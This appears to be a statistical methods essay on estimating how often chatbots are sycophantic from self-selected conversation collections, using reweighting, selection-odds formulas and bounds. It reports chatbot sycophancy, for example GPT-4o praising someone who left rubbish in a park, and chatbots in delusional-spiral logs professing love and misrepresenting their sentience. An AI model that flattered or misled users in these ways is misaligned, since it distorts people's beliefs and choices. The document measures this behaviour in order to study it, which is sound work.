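# Estimating how often chatbots are sycophantic from self-selected conversations: reweighting and bounds

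## The quantity to be estimated and the conversations available

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes tell users what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that the chatbot agrees with or praises a user more than a frank answer would. For example, it is sycophantic to praise a weak business plan but not a good one. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o model in response to public concern about this behaviour.

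It is hard for outsiders to find out how often chatbots are sycophantic, because the companies hold the full logs. Outsiders work mostly from conversations that users chose to share, donate or let someone record, and these may differ from the rest. Survey statisticians face the same problem with people who volunteer for polls. Some of their methods reweight the volunteers to resemble the population, while others produce a range that should contain the true figure instead of a single estimate. With either approach, the researcher first has to define the quantity to be estimated and then find out how the conversations got into the sample.

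### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is easiest to recognise when a user states a checkable falsehood ("I think Nice is the capital of France") and the chatbot goes along with it. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that requests for personal advice rarely contain such a claim. They propose a wider notion, social sycophancy, defined as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. In one of their examples, a person found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. People on the Reddit forum where the question came from judged that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

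The estimated rate of sycophancy depends heavily on how broadly it is defined. Cheng and colleagues put about 3,000 open-ended advice questions to eight models and counted how often the replies accepted the question's premise without challenge. The models did so 90% of the time on average, and human respondents did so 60% of the time. The models offered emotional validation 76% of the time, compared with 22% for people. Counting every accepted premise as sycophancy will give a very high rate, and much of what is counted will be behaviour that most people show too. The narrower definition requires comparing the reply with a frank answer, which somebody has to imagine. In large studies, a language model or classifier, called the judge, makes this comparison, and its mistakes carry over into every rate computed from its labels.

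Test results of this kind are also easy to mistake for rates in everyday use. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) describes a later study by Cheng and her colleagues in *Science*, in which 11 models affirmed the user's behaviour in 51% of Reddit threads where the community had found the user in the wrong. The researchers picked those threads for that verdict, so the 51% measures how models handle hard cases. The rate in everyday use also depends on how often real users bring such cases to a chatbot.

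### Units and populations

Prevalence is the share of units in a stated population that contain sycophancy. The unit is usually a conversation, but it can be a single reply or a user. The target population is the full set of conversations the estimate should describe, on a named product in a named period.

Both choices change the answer even when nobody disputes a single label. Suppose a product had four users last week.

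| User | Conversations | Replies | Sycophantic replies | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, about a break-up | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 6, all about code | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 2, a family quarrel and a translation | 8 | 1 | 1 (the quarrel) |
| Dev | 1, about a job offer | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 50 | 3 | 2 |

Four different rates of sycophancy are correct here, depending on the unit counted and the population. Three of the 50 replies are sycophantic (6%), two of the ten conversations contain sycophancy (20%), and two of the four users encountered it (50%). If the population is limited to the three conversations that ask for advice, two contain sycophancy (67%).

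The length of conversations matters for the same reason. If each reply has a chance *p* of being sycophantic, independently of the others, a conversation of *n* replies contains at least one sycophantic reply with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 3%, that is about 6% for two replies and about 17% for six. Real collections differ by this much: Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, report an average of 1.7 turns per conversation in one large public log and 6.0 in the histories that they gathered themselves, a turn being one user message with its reply. The same chatbot could look nearly three times as sycophantic in the second collection as in the first. (Replies are hardly independent in practice. A chatbot that has given way once may well do so again, and that would narrow the gap.)

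### A random sample drawn by the platform

A company can draw a random sample from its own logs, giving every conversation the same chance of selection. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT*, but they studied what people use the product for. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a sycophancy rate from a sample of this kind in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026).

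The company took a random sample of 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier picked out 37,657 of these, roughly 6%, in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. An automatic grader judged sycophancy by whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations.

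The rate varied widely by subject, reaching 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, which implies that they supplied about a third of the sycophantic ones and that the rate in the rest was about 7%. The grader also found sycophancy more often when users pushed back against Claude (18% of conversations) than when they did not (9%). Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. With pushback in about 16% of all conversations, the 18% and 9% rates average to 10% rather than the headline 9%, so they are only approximate components of that figure.

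The 9% rate covers only guidance conversations, which make up 6% of the filtered sample, so sycophantic guidance conversations are about 0.5% of that sample. Anthropic gives no rate for the other 94%, where Claude may also have praised somebody's code or essay too warmly. If the grader's labels are right, 0.5% is therefore a lower bound for the sample as a whole. The filter for unique users also changes the population a little. If it kept one conversation per person, someone with fifty conversations was more likely than someone with one to appear in the original million, but everyone who appeared counted only once after filtering.

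The period the conversations come from also matters. Anthropic used the findings to train its next models and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. That comparison comes from a stress test that gave the models real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, so it does not provide a new estimate of prevalence. It is still reason enough not to apply the spring figure to later models.

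The study covers one product, and Anthropic says its users are not a representative sample of the population. The grader was a Claude model, Sonnet 4.5. Staff checked a small subset of its labels by hand, using conversations that users had submitted through the feedback button, so the sample for this check was self-selected. Anthropic drew the study's sample, wrote the grading instructions and published the result, and it describes no outside check.

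### Where outsiders' conversations come from

Researchers outside the companies cannot draw such a sample. They have self-selected samples, which contain conversations that users chose to share, donate or have logged. For each sample, it is most useful to know who decides whether a conversation is included, and whether that person has read the reply by then. Someone who has read it can choose based on whether the reply was sycophantic, which is what the researcher wants to count.

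Public sharing is the clearest case of self-selection. ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share through a Chrome extension, deciding on each one after reading the replies. Researchers were downloading these conversations from the site by June 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* described Vicuna, a chatbot trained on them.

Later products had a built-in share button that creates a public link. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, searched the Internet Archive for such links on five platforms and saved the conversations they led to. Here too the user decides whether to share after reading the conversation, but the link must also have been archived, a second selection step over which the user has little control. Yan and colleagues expect that people share the exchanges they consider appropriate or valuable. *Chatbot Confessions*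 (2026) uses 102,627 shared conversations collected from web archives in August 2025. Not all of this sharing was deliberate. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, some of them highly personal, and that OpenAI withdrew the feature that allowed this because it made accidental sharing too easy.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the first million conversations collected from free chatbots that the Allen Institute for AI hosted using OpenAI's models. Visitors could use the chatbots without an account in return for agreeing, on two successive screens, to the recording and publication of what they typed. Because they agreed once, before seeing any replies, they could not pick only the flattering exchanges to share, though a visitor who disliked the replies could still stop coming back.

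WildChat has other distortions. Karnam and colleagues point out that people who know they are being recorded may behave differently. *Trust No Bot* (2024) suggests that users may have chosen WildChat specifically for sensitive or disallowed tasks, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity encouraged conversations people would avoid on a site that requires registration. Use is also very uneven. In the enlarged release, WildChat-4.8M, nearly 95% of users held a single conversation, but Karnam and colleagues found 837 users with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. A random sample of 300 of these users averaged 418 conversations each. If that average holds for all 837, then 0.03% of users account for roughly 7% of the conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research by Hicke and Tomlinson in which such power users were markedly more dominant in WildChat than in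 a random sample of logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

The institute selects conversations again after the chatbot has replied. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the public version of WildChat-4.8M contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic. Karnam and colleagues count 4,743,336 conversations in the release, while Yan and colleagues list 3,199,860 for WildChat. If the toxicity filter explains the whole difference, it removed about a third of the conversations.

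Another group of conversations comes from sites for comparing models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a free website where visitors could talk to one model, to two anonymous models side by side, or to two models they chose. Users decide whether to contribute their conversations when they accept the terms of use, before they read any replies. The collection is of limited use for studying any commercial product, because about half of the conversations are with one version of Vicuna and only 7,304 are with GPT-4.

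The same site later became LMArena, which published a newer set of "battles" between two models (LMArena, 2025). Each record holds a visitor's verdict on two replies to their own prompt. Visitors vote after reading both replies, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes, and an exchange they abandon halfway has no vote.

Donation comes closest to a sample of people. European data-protection law gives individuals the right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. To build the InVivoGPT collection, Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, to request their ChatGPT histories and hand them over. The fee for the conversations was $5. Donors decide after reading every reply, but they donate the whole history at once, so they can favour particular conversations only by deleting others beforehand. Selection is instead among people, since donors had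 to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes light users. Of the donors, 61% were men and 30% paid for a subscription. The histories stay on secure servers and are not shared with third parties, so other researchers cannot label them for sycophancy. Volunteers also contribute their chats without pay through schemes such as the ShareLM browser plugin.

| Collection | Conversations | Period | Chatbots |
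|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT (a common snapshot) | 94,145 | in circulation by June 2023 | ChatGPT |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | April 2023 to October 2025 | ChatGPT (72%), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude (under 1%) |
| WildChat, first release | 1,039,785 | April 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| WildChat-4.8M | 4,743,336 | April 2023 to July 2025 | OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to o1 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | April to August 2023 | 25 models, mostly open ones |
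| LMArena release | about 140,000 | 17 April to 25 July 2025 | pairs of competing models |
| InVivoGPT | 138,231 | December 2022 to January 2026 | ChatGPT |

### How far the collections differ

A raw rate from any one of these collections may be far from the rate among chatbot users in general, as measurements of toxicity show. Zhao and colleagues report that at least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10.46% of user messages in WildChat. When they ran one of the detectors, OpenAI's moderation tool, over several collections, it flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample of 1,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.16% in ShareGPT. The highest rate is 38 times the lowest. Yan and colleagues later obtained 2.9% for ShareChat with OpenAI's tool, 18 times the rate in ShareGPT, although users made the conversations in both collections public. The collections also differ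 in language, date and model, so selection may not explain the whole gap, and sycophancy may vary more or less than toxicity does.

In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) measured overall differences between collections of conversations by training a classifier to identify each conversation's source from the user's messages alone. With seven collections to choose from, the classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. They then compared three of the collections in pairs, using subsets matched on topic, the user's goal, how later messages followed from earlier ones, and length. Matching lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

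Researchers would normally have variables like these for adjusting one collection to resemble another, but matching on them leaves most of the detectable difference in place. Suh and Chang did not test whether the remaining difference is related to sycophancy, and it could be something harmless, such as phrasing. If it is related to sycophancy, a sample can match its target population on every recorded variable and still give the wrong rate.

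## How self-selection distorts a sycophancy rate

The error in the sample rate depends on how much more or less likely sycophantic conversations are to enter the sample than other conversations. If both are equally likely on average, the sample rate is right apart from random error. If users are more willing to donate sycophantic conversations, the rate is too high, and a short calculation gives the size of the error.

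### The selection-odds formula

Let a share *p* of the *N* conversations in the target population contain sycophancy. Each conversation has an inclusion probability, the chance that it ends up in the sample. Call the average inclusion probability π₁ for sycophantic conversations and π₀ for the others. On average, the sample will contain *Np*π₁ sycophantic conversations and *N*(1 − *p*)π₀ others. Dividing the one by the other gives the odds of sycophancy in the sample, meaning the number of sycophantic conversations for each one that is not:

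sample odds = *p* / (1 − *p*) × π₁ / π₀

The odds of sycophancy in the sample are therefore the population odds multiplied by π₁/π₀. This multiplier, the selection ratio, is how many times as likely a sycophantic conversation is to enter the sample as a non-sycophantic one.

If the true rate is 9%, the population odds are 9 to 91, or 0.099. A selection ratio of 2 doubles the odds in the sample to 0.198, a rate of 0.198/1.198, or 16.5%. Other ratios give the following results.

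| Selection ratio | Rate in the sample when the true rate is 9% |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.4% |
| 1/2 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 16.5% |
| 4 | 28.3% |
| 10 | 49.7% |

The formula does not include sample size. The sample rate would be 16.5% whether users released 0.2% of their sycophantic conversations and 0.1% of the rest, or 80% and 40%.

### The running example

From here on, we compare methods using one invented sample. Its target population has a million conversations, to keep the numbers round. We take the share of relationship conversations and the sycophancy rates from Anthropic's study of personal guidance, and set the rate outside relationships at 6.8% so that the overall rate matches the study's 9%.

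In a hypothetical sample, users donated 1,000 conversations. Half are about relationships, because people with relationship troubles are more eager to donate. For both relationship conversations and the rest, we also assume, for illustration, that users are twice as likely to donate a conversation if it is sycophantic.

| | Relationships | Other guidance | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the population | 120,000 | 880,000 | 1,000,000 |
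| Sycophantic | 30,000 (25%) | 60,000 (6.8%) | 90,000 (9.0%) |
| Conversations in the sample | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Sycophantic | 200 (40%) | 64 (12.8%) | 264 (26.4%) |

Among relationship conversations, the population odds of sycophancy are 1 to 3, or 25%. Doubling them gives 2 to 3, or 40%. Doubling the odds in the other group raises its rate from 6.8% to 12.8%. The two groups are the same size in the sample, so the overall rate is the average of the two, 26.4%, which is nearly three times the true rate. An outside researcher would see only the last two rows.

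The selection ratio is about 3.6 across the whole sample but only 2 within each group, because the sample has a surplus of relationship conversations, which are more often sycophantic to begin with. The sample rate would have been 15.9% if donors had favoured relationship conversations regardless of sycophancy, and 16.5% if they had favoured sycophantic conversations regardless of topic. In this example the two distortions are about equally large, and both raise the rate.

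### Why more conversations do not help

A more general formula covers outcomes that are not simply yes or no, such as a sycophancy score from 1 to 10. Let *R* be 1 for a conversation in the sample and 0 for one outside it, and let *Y* be the outcome. Then

sample average − population average = Cov(*R*, *Y*) / average of *R*

The covariance, Cov(*R*, *Y*), is the average of *R* × *Y* minus the product of the averages of *R* and *Y*. In the running example, *R* × *Y* equals 1 for 264 conversations in a million, so its average is 0.000264. The product of the averages is 0.001 × 0.09, or 0.00009. The difference is 0.000174, and dividing it by the average of *R*, 0.001, gives 0.174, the gap of 17.4 percentage points between 26.4% and 9%.

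The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, split this error into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between inclusion and the outcome, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, *f* is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much it varies between conversations. In the running example, ρ = 0.0192, the middle factor is 31.6 and σ = 0.286, which multiply to 0.174 again. A correlation of 0.02 would count as negligible in most research, but here it nearly triples the rate because the sample covers only a thousandth of the population.

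Meng shows that the error of a self-selected sample is √(*N* − 1) × ρ times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, where *N* is the population size and the standard error is the typical size of a random sample's chance error. For a population of a million conversations and ρ = 0.0192, that is 19 times. He also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would have the same average squared error. For the running example this is σ² divided by the squared bias, or about 2.7, so three guidance conversations drawn at random would give about as good an estimate as the thousand donated ones.

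Meng illustrates this with the 2016 US presidential election. He used a large online survey to estimate ρ for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump, and got about −0.005. With that correlation, a combined poll of 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. In the terms used above, the selection ratio is about 0.9. If the electorate were evenly divided, 47.5% of the sample would be for Trump, while the usual margin of error would be less than 0.07 of a percentage point.

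A larger sample makes this problem harder to see. The usual 95% margin of error for the 1,000 invented donations is 2.7 points around 26.4%. With 100,000 donations self-selected in the same way, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points, but the estimate stays at 26.4%. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The bias is guaranteed to shrink only when the sample approaches the entire population, because few conversations are then left out.

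However, the correlation ρ is a poor guide to how donors behave. In the sample of 100,000, the middle factor falls to 3 and ρ rises to 0.20, although donors are as selective as before. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to researchers who had applied Meng's measure to large surveys, stresses that a rise in the correlation need not mean that sampling has become more biased. It also objects that the measure leaves out errors other than sampling bias, which for sycophancy would include a judge's wrong labels. The selection ratio also leaves out these errors, but it stays the same when a collection grows but donors' habits do not change.

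Researchers can't calculate either quantity from the sample alone, because it leaves out the other conversations. If they later learn the true figure, they can work backwards from it, as Meng did with election results and *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) did with vaccination benchmarks. For sycophancy, comparable benchmarks would have to come from the chatbot companies.

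### People, conversations and filters

A conversation reaches a researcher only if its user takes part, the user releases it, and it passes any filters. Each step has its own selection ratio, calculated among conversations that passed the previous step, and the overall ratio is their product. Suppose sycophantic conversations are 1.5 times as likely as others to belong to someone who takes part, twice as likely to be released by participants, and 0.8 times as likely to pass a filter once released. The overall ratio is then 1.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 2.4, which would turn a true rate of 9% into an observed rate of 19%.

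When people donate their complete chat histories, selection mainly affects whose conversations are included. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan were paid to export everything in their ChatGPT accounts. Donors sometimes differ from people who decline. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who donated their logs from Character.AI, a site for chatting with invented characters, disclosed more about themselves and had lower well-being than those who did not. If chatbots' responses to such users are gentler, their histories will contain more sycophancy even though nobody selected flattering conversations. But *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found almost no difference in ChatGPT use between established users who also donated their survey-work records and those who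 did not.

Feedback buttons, like public sharing, produce a self-selected sample of conversations. When a claude.ai user presses thumbs up or thumbs down under a response, that also sends the conversation to Anthropic.

Filtering comes last, and researchers often add their own filters. Before studying WildChat-4.8M, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) removed internet addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks or had more than 161 conversations. This made sense because they were using addresses to stand in for individual users. The step removed only 0.2% of the addresses but about a fifth of the conversations. Such a filter changes the sycophancy rate if chatbots are more or less sycophantic toward the heaviest users than toward everyone else.

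### WildChat's users compared with a random sample

Hicke and Tomlinson had a random sample from a commercial product, which outsiders usually lack. Tomlinson works at Microsoft, and they drew 11,905 users of Bing Copilot, the chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine, from the 2024 logs. They sampled separately by how many days people had used it, so that heavy and light users were both well represented. A language model then sorted the conversations by subject and purpose.

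WildChat's users most closely resembled the heaviest users of Copilot. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the mix of subjects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.28 between WildChat and Copilot's light users, and 0.19 between WildChat and Copilot's heavy users. Even among people who used WildChat on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations, compared with 3.5% for Copilot's light users. Programming made up 14.5% compared with 5.1%, and travel 0.6% compared with 3.2%. WildChat also contains many prompts that follow identical templates, apparently sent by software. These became so common later in the collection that the researchers based their main analysis on conversations from before September 2024.

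Some of the gap must come from the products themselves, since people go to a search engine's chatbot to look things up. We therefore can't use Copilot's users to infer what WildChat would look like without self-selection. But the comparison does show that a sample can be atypical even when people agree to be recorded before seeing any replies, as WildChat's visitors did.

More than a third of the half a million English conversations that Hicke and Tomlinson's *AI Fiction in the Wild* examined in WildChat's first release involved generating fiction. The paper did not measure sycophancy, but these conversations probably lower its rate. Someone who asks for a story usually isn't asking for an opinion, so the chatbot has little opportunity to agree too much, although a writer who wants feedback may get too much praise. Programming conversations probably lower the rate too. A raw rate from WildChat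 may therefore underestimate sycophancy in a product that people often use for personal advice.

Hicke and Tomlinson also found that heavy users of Copilot behaved differently from light users from the start, and that individuals changed little over time. If all the donors in a study have long histories, their first few conversations therefore cannot substitute for those of light users.

### Ignorable and non-ignorable selection

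These distortions are much easier to repair when selection is ignorable, meaning that a sycophantic conversation is as likely to be included as a non-sycophantic one with the same values on the recorded variables. Otherwise, selection is non-ignorable.

Selection in the running example would be ignorable if donors favoured relationship conversations without regard to sycophancy. The rates within the two groups would be correct, at 25% and 6.8%, and only the mix of subjects would be wrong. A researcher who knew the true mix could recover the overall rate of 9%. The doubling makes selection non-ignorable because it raises the rates within the groups to 40% and 12.8%. Both are above 9%, so no mix of the two can produce the correct overall rate.

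Whether selection is ignorable can depend on what the researcher has recorded, even when users behave the same way. Anthropic found that Claude is sycophantic more often when users push back. Suppose people are more likely to share conversations in which they pushed back, but among those are no more likely to share the ones where Claude gave in. If the researcher has recorded only the subject, sycophantic conversations will be over-represented within each subject, and selection is non-ignorable. Labelling each transcript for pushback as well makes selection ignorable, and this is practical because pushback is visible in the text. A user's pleasure at a reply often leaves no trace in the transcript, and in those cases researchers cannot label it.

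### Whether users over- or under-supply sycophancy

People who feel that a chatbot has harmed them have a reason to share their worst conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed logs from people who reported such harm. Every participant's chatbot had professed romantic love or a strong bond of friendship, and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. This 100% rate helps show how these episodes unfold, but it comes from people who volunteered because something had gone wrong. The researchers do not regard the sample as representative.

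Embarrassment has the opposite effect. Someone whose chatbot spent weeks telling them they were a prophet may not want strangers to read those conversations, so ordinary collections may contain too few of them. According to *DelusionEval* (2026), existing logs of general use do not capture the topics and emotional dynamics found in the conversations of vulnerable people. Users may also fail to notice sycophancy and so not complain about it. If they enjoyed the flattery, they may share it as an example of a good answer.

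The best evidence on how users feel about such conversations comes from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to hold false beliefs, borrow moral judgements or act against their own values. This risk differs from sycophancy but overlaps with it, as sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

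Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than average. This held even when the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief, which suggests that these users had not noticed the problem. Ratings were well below average when users had already acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements, and many of those users expressed regret. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later felt the words were not their own.

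The sycophancy rate in a collection therefore depends on when people choose what to share and whether the collection gathers conversations they liked or disliked. Someone might proudly share a conversation on the day and submit it as a complaint a month later. Suppose, with invented figures, that users give a thumbs up to 90% of the sycophantic conversations they rate and to 80% of the others. Among the liked conversations, the selection ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1, and a true rate of 9% becomes 10%. Among the disliked ones, the ratio is 10/20, or 0.5, and the rate becomes 4.7%. Sycophantic conversations would then be underrepresented among complaints, although the logs of harmed users might suggest the opposite.

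The real ratings cover only conversations that somebody chose to rate, so they cannot show whether sycophantic conversations are more likely to be rated. Sharma and colleagues warn that the rated conversations may over-represent problematic ones. They also found that disempowerment potential rose in these conversations during 2025, but could not tell whether Claude or the people giving feedback had changed. They suggest that as models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may leave feedback about them. Troubling conversations would then make up a growing share of those rated, and this change in selection would look like a change in the chatbot. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

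A self-selected sample may overstate or understate sycophancy. The complete ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected can include a list of the conversations each donor had shared with others, though donors were free to leave that file out. Comparing the odds of sycophancy in the shared conversations with the odds in the donors' whole histories would directly estimate how much a sample of shared conversations inflates or deflates the odds, at least among people willing to donate.

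## Weighting conversations by their estimated chance of inclusion

If users are nine times as likely to donate one kind of conversation as another, each donated conversation of the second kind should count nine times as much as one of the first. Inverse-propensity weighting does this by giving every sampled conversation a weight of one over its inclusion probability. Survey statisticians have used such weights since the 1950s, but they usually set the probabilities themselves when they drew the sample. Researchers working with donated conversations have to estimate the probabilities, which is most of the difficulty.

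### The weighted estimator

Suppose a chatbot had 100,000 conversations last month, and users donated 1,000 of them. Heavy users account for 10% of all conversations but half of the donated ones.

| | Heavy users | Light users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the population | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Conversations in the sample | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Sycophantic | 150 (30%) | 50 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
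| Inclusion probability | 1 in 20 | 1 in 180 | |
| Weight | 20 | 180 | |

The raw rate is 20%. With the weights, the 150 sycophantic conversations from heavy users represent 3,000 in the population, and the 50 from light users represent 9,000. The weighted rate is therefore 12,000 out of 100,000, or 12%.

In general, let *y* be 1 for a sycophantic conversation and 0 for any other, and let π be the conversation's inclusion probability. The estimator is

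estimated rate = sum of *y*/π ÷ sum of 1/π

with both sums taken over the sample. A conversation with an inclusion probability of 1 in 180 is usually absent, but it counts 180 times when it appears, so on average it adds exactly 1 to the bottom sum. If it is sycophantic, it also adds 1 to the top sum on average. The bottom sum therefore estimates the number of conversations in the population and the top sum the number of sycophantic ones. In a large sample, their ratio will be close to the true rate.

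An outsider who knows the size of the population could divide by that instead of by the sum of the weights. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, recommend dividing by the sum of the weights even then, and doing so gave smaller errors in their simulations whenever the inclusion probabilities came from a correct model. It also only requires knowing how likely conversations are to enter the sample relative to one another, because doubling every inclusion probability leaves the estimate unchanged.

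### What the weights assume

The calculation gives the right answer only if selection is ignorable, which it is not in the running example. A researcher who knew the true mix of topics would calculate that 1 in 240 relationship conversations and 1 in 1,760 other conversations entered the sample. Weights of 240 and 1,760 lower the estimate from 26.4% to 16.1%, which removes about 60% of the error. To reach the true 9%, the researcher would also have to know that donors released 1 in 150 of the sycophantic relationship conversations but only 1 in 300 of the other relationship conversations, and the sample contains no information about this difference.

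Weighting also requires overlap, meaning every kind of conversation in the target population has some chance of inclusion. Chat collections often break this rule by design. InVivoGPT, for example, excludes light users.

Finally, the model that supplies the probabilities has to be correct. Researchers can estimate the probabilities by counting if there are only two groups of users, but once they include topic, length, language, month and amount of use, most combinations contain few conversations or none, and they have to fit a formula instead. They usually use logistic regression, in which each variable multiplies the odds of inclusion by a fixed factor. That formula would be wrong if, say, heavy users donated mainly work conversations and light users mainly personal ones, unless the researcher added a term for the combination. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of an incorrect model on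 an artificial population of 20,000 in which four variables governed selection. The weighted estimates failed when they left one of the four out of the model.

### Panels in which non-donors answered a survey

Researchers can estimate the chance of donation directly if they recruit a panel, survey everyone in it and then ask for chat logs. They have survey answers from the people who refused, so they can fit a model of who donates. If 40% of panel members without a partner donate and 20% of those with a partner do, each donor without a partner stands for 2.5 panel members and each donor with a partner stands for five.

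*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the Character.AI study mentioned earlier, had this design. The researchers paid 1,131 American users of the site $4 each to take a survey and offered another $20 for chat logs. Only 237 (21%) donated. Single people had about 1.5 times the odds of donating, and people who had used the site for longer were also more likely to donate. Using chatbots mainly for companionship made no detectable difference to whether people donated. Donors also differed from non-donors in self-disclosure and well-being, as described earlier.

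It is less clear whether heavy users were more likely to donate their logs. Zhang and colleagues write that donors used chatbots more intensively, but their regression table and its caption show that more intensive users were less likely to donate. Anyone weighting these logs would first have to resolve this discrepancy, because it determines whether heavy users' conversations should get more or less weight.

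Such weights would make the donors resemble the panel, but the panel was itself selective. Members had to be on Prolific, to have used Character.AI for more than a month and to have talked to at least three characters. Donors also chose which conversations to share and could black out passages, and a model of who donates can't correct for those omissions.

Agreeing to donate and completing the donation are also separate steps. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a study by Keusch and colleagues of more than 900 German Facebook users. About 80% were willing to donate their data, but only about a third of those completed the process. People who gave up over a failed download may differ little from donors in what their chatbots told them, while people who refused because their chats were embarrassing may differ a lot, so it makes sense to model the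 two steps separately where the data allow.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* reports a more reassuring but narrower comparison. Its researchers asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to share their records of paid survey work on Prolific, and 425 did. Those 425 had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, compared with 0.259 for the 342 who did not share their records. Both groups had a median of 1.18 messages a day.

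Everyone in this comparison had already donated their chats, and the new request was for something else. The more relevant drop came earlier, when only 767 (27%) of the 2,884 people eligible for the original study completed it and donated. The researchers do not compare those 767 with the rest, so their result cannot show whether people who donate chats resemble people who keep them private. Groups that use chatbots a similar amount may also differ in their rates of sycophancy. But since the researchers have the chats of all 767, they could label those of people who agreed to the second request and those of people who didn't, then calculate a selection ratio for that request.

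### Models for selection that depends on the outcome

Zhang and colleagues used a selection model devised by the economist James Heckman instead of weighting their donors. The model tries to correct for selection even when it is non-ignorable. Applied to sycophancy, it would have two equations. The first would use a person's recorded traits, plus an unrecorded remainder, *u*, to predict whether they donate. The second would use recorded traits, plus another remainder, *v*, to predict how sycophantic their conversations are. Researchers could check the second equation's predictions only for donors.

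Weighting assumes that *u* and *v* are unrelated, whereas the Heckman model estimates their correlation. People who donate even though their traits made it unlikely must have a high *u*. If their conversations are also more sycophantic than their traits would predict, then under the model this is evidence that the same unrecorded factors drive both donation and sycophancy. The model then lowers its estimate for people who did not donate.

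The standard model also assumes that *u* and *v* follow a joint normal distribution. To be reliable, it needs a variable that affects donation but does not directly affect the outcome, such as a randomly varied payment. If researchers offered some people $5 and others $40 at random, the two groups would be alike before the offer, so any systematic difference between their donors would have to come from selection.

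In their main analysis of well-being and chat logs, Zhang and colleagues had no variable that appeared only in the donation equation. That equation contains length of use, gender, age and relationship status, all of which are also in the well-being equation. The correction therefore depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution. The donation equation also omits self-disclosure and intensity of use, both of which had predicted donation.

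Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples*, use a different sort of variable, one that must be related to the outcome but must not affect inclusion among units with the same outcome and the same values on the other variables. For chat logs, an unannounced change of model might qualify. Suppose a company randomly assigned half of all conversations to version A, which is sycophantic in 5% of them, and half to version B, which is sycophantic in 20%. If users are twice as likely to donate sycophantic conversations as other conversations, B will supply 53% of the donations. A researcher who knew about the even split could calculate the selection ratio of 2 from B's share of the donations and each version's rate of sycophancy among them.

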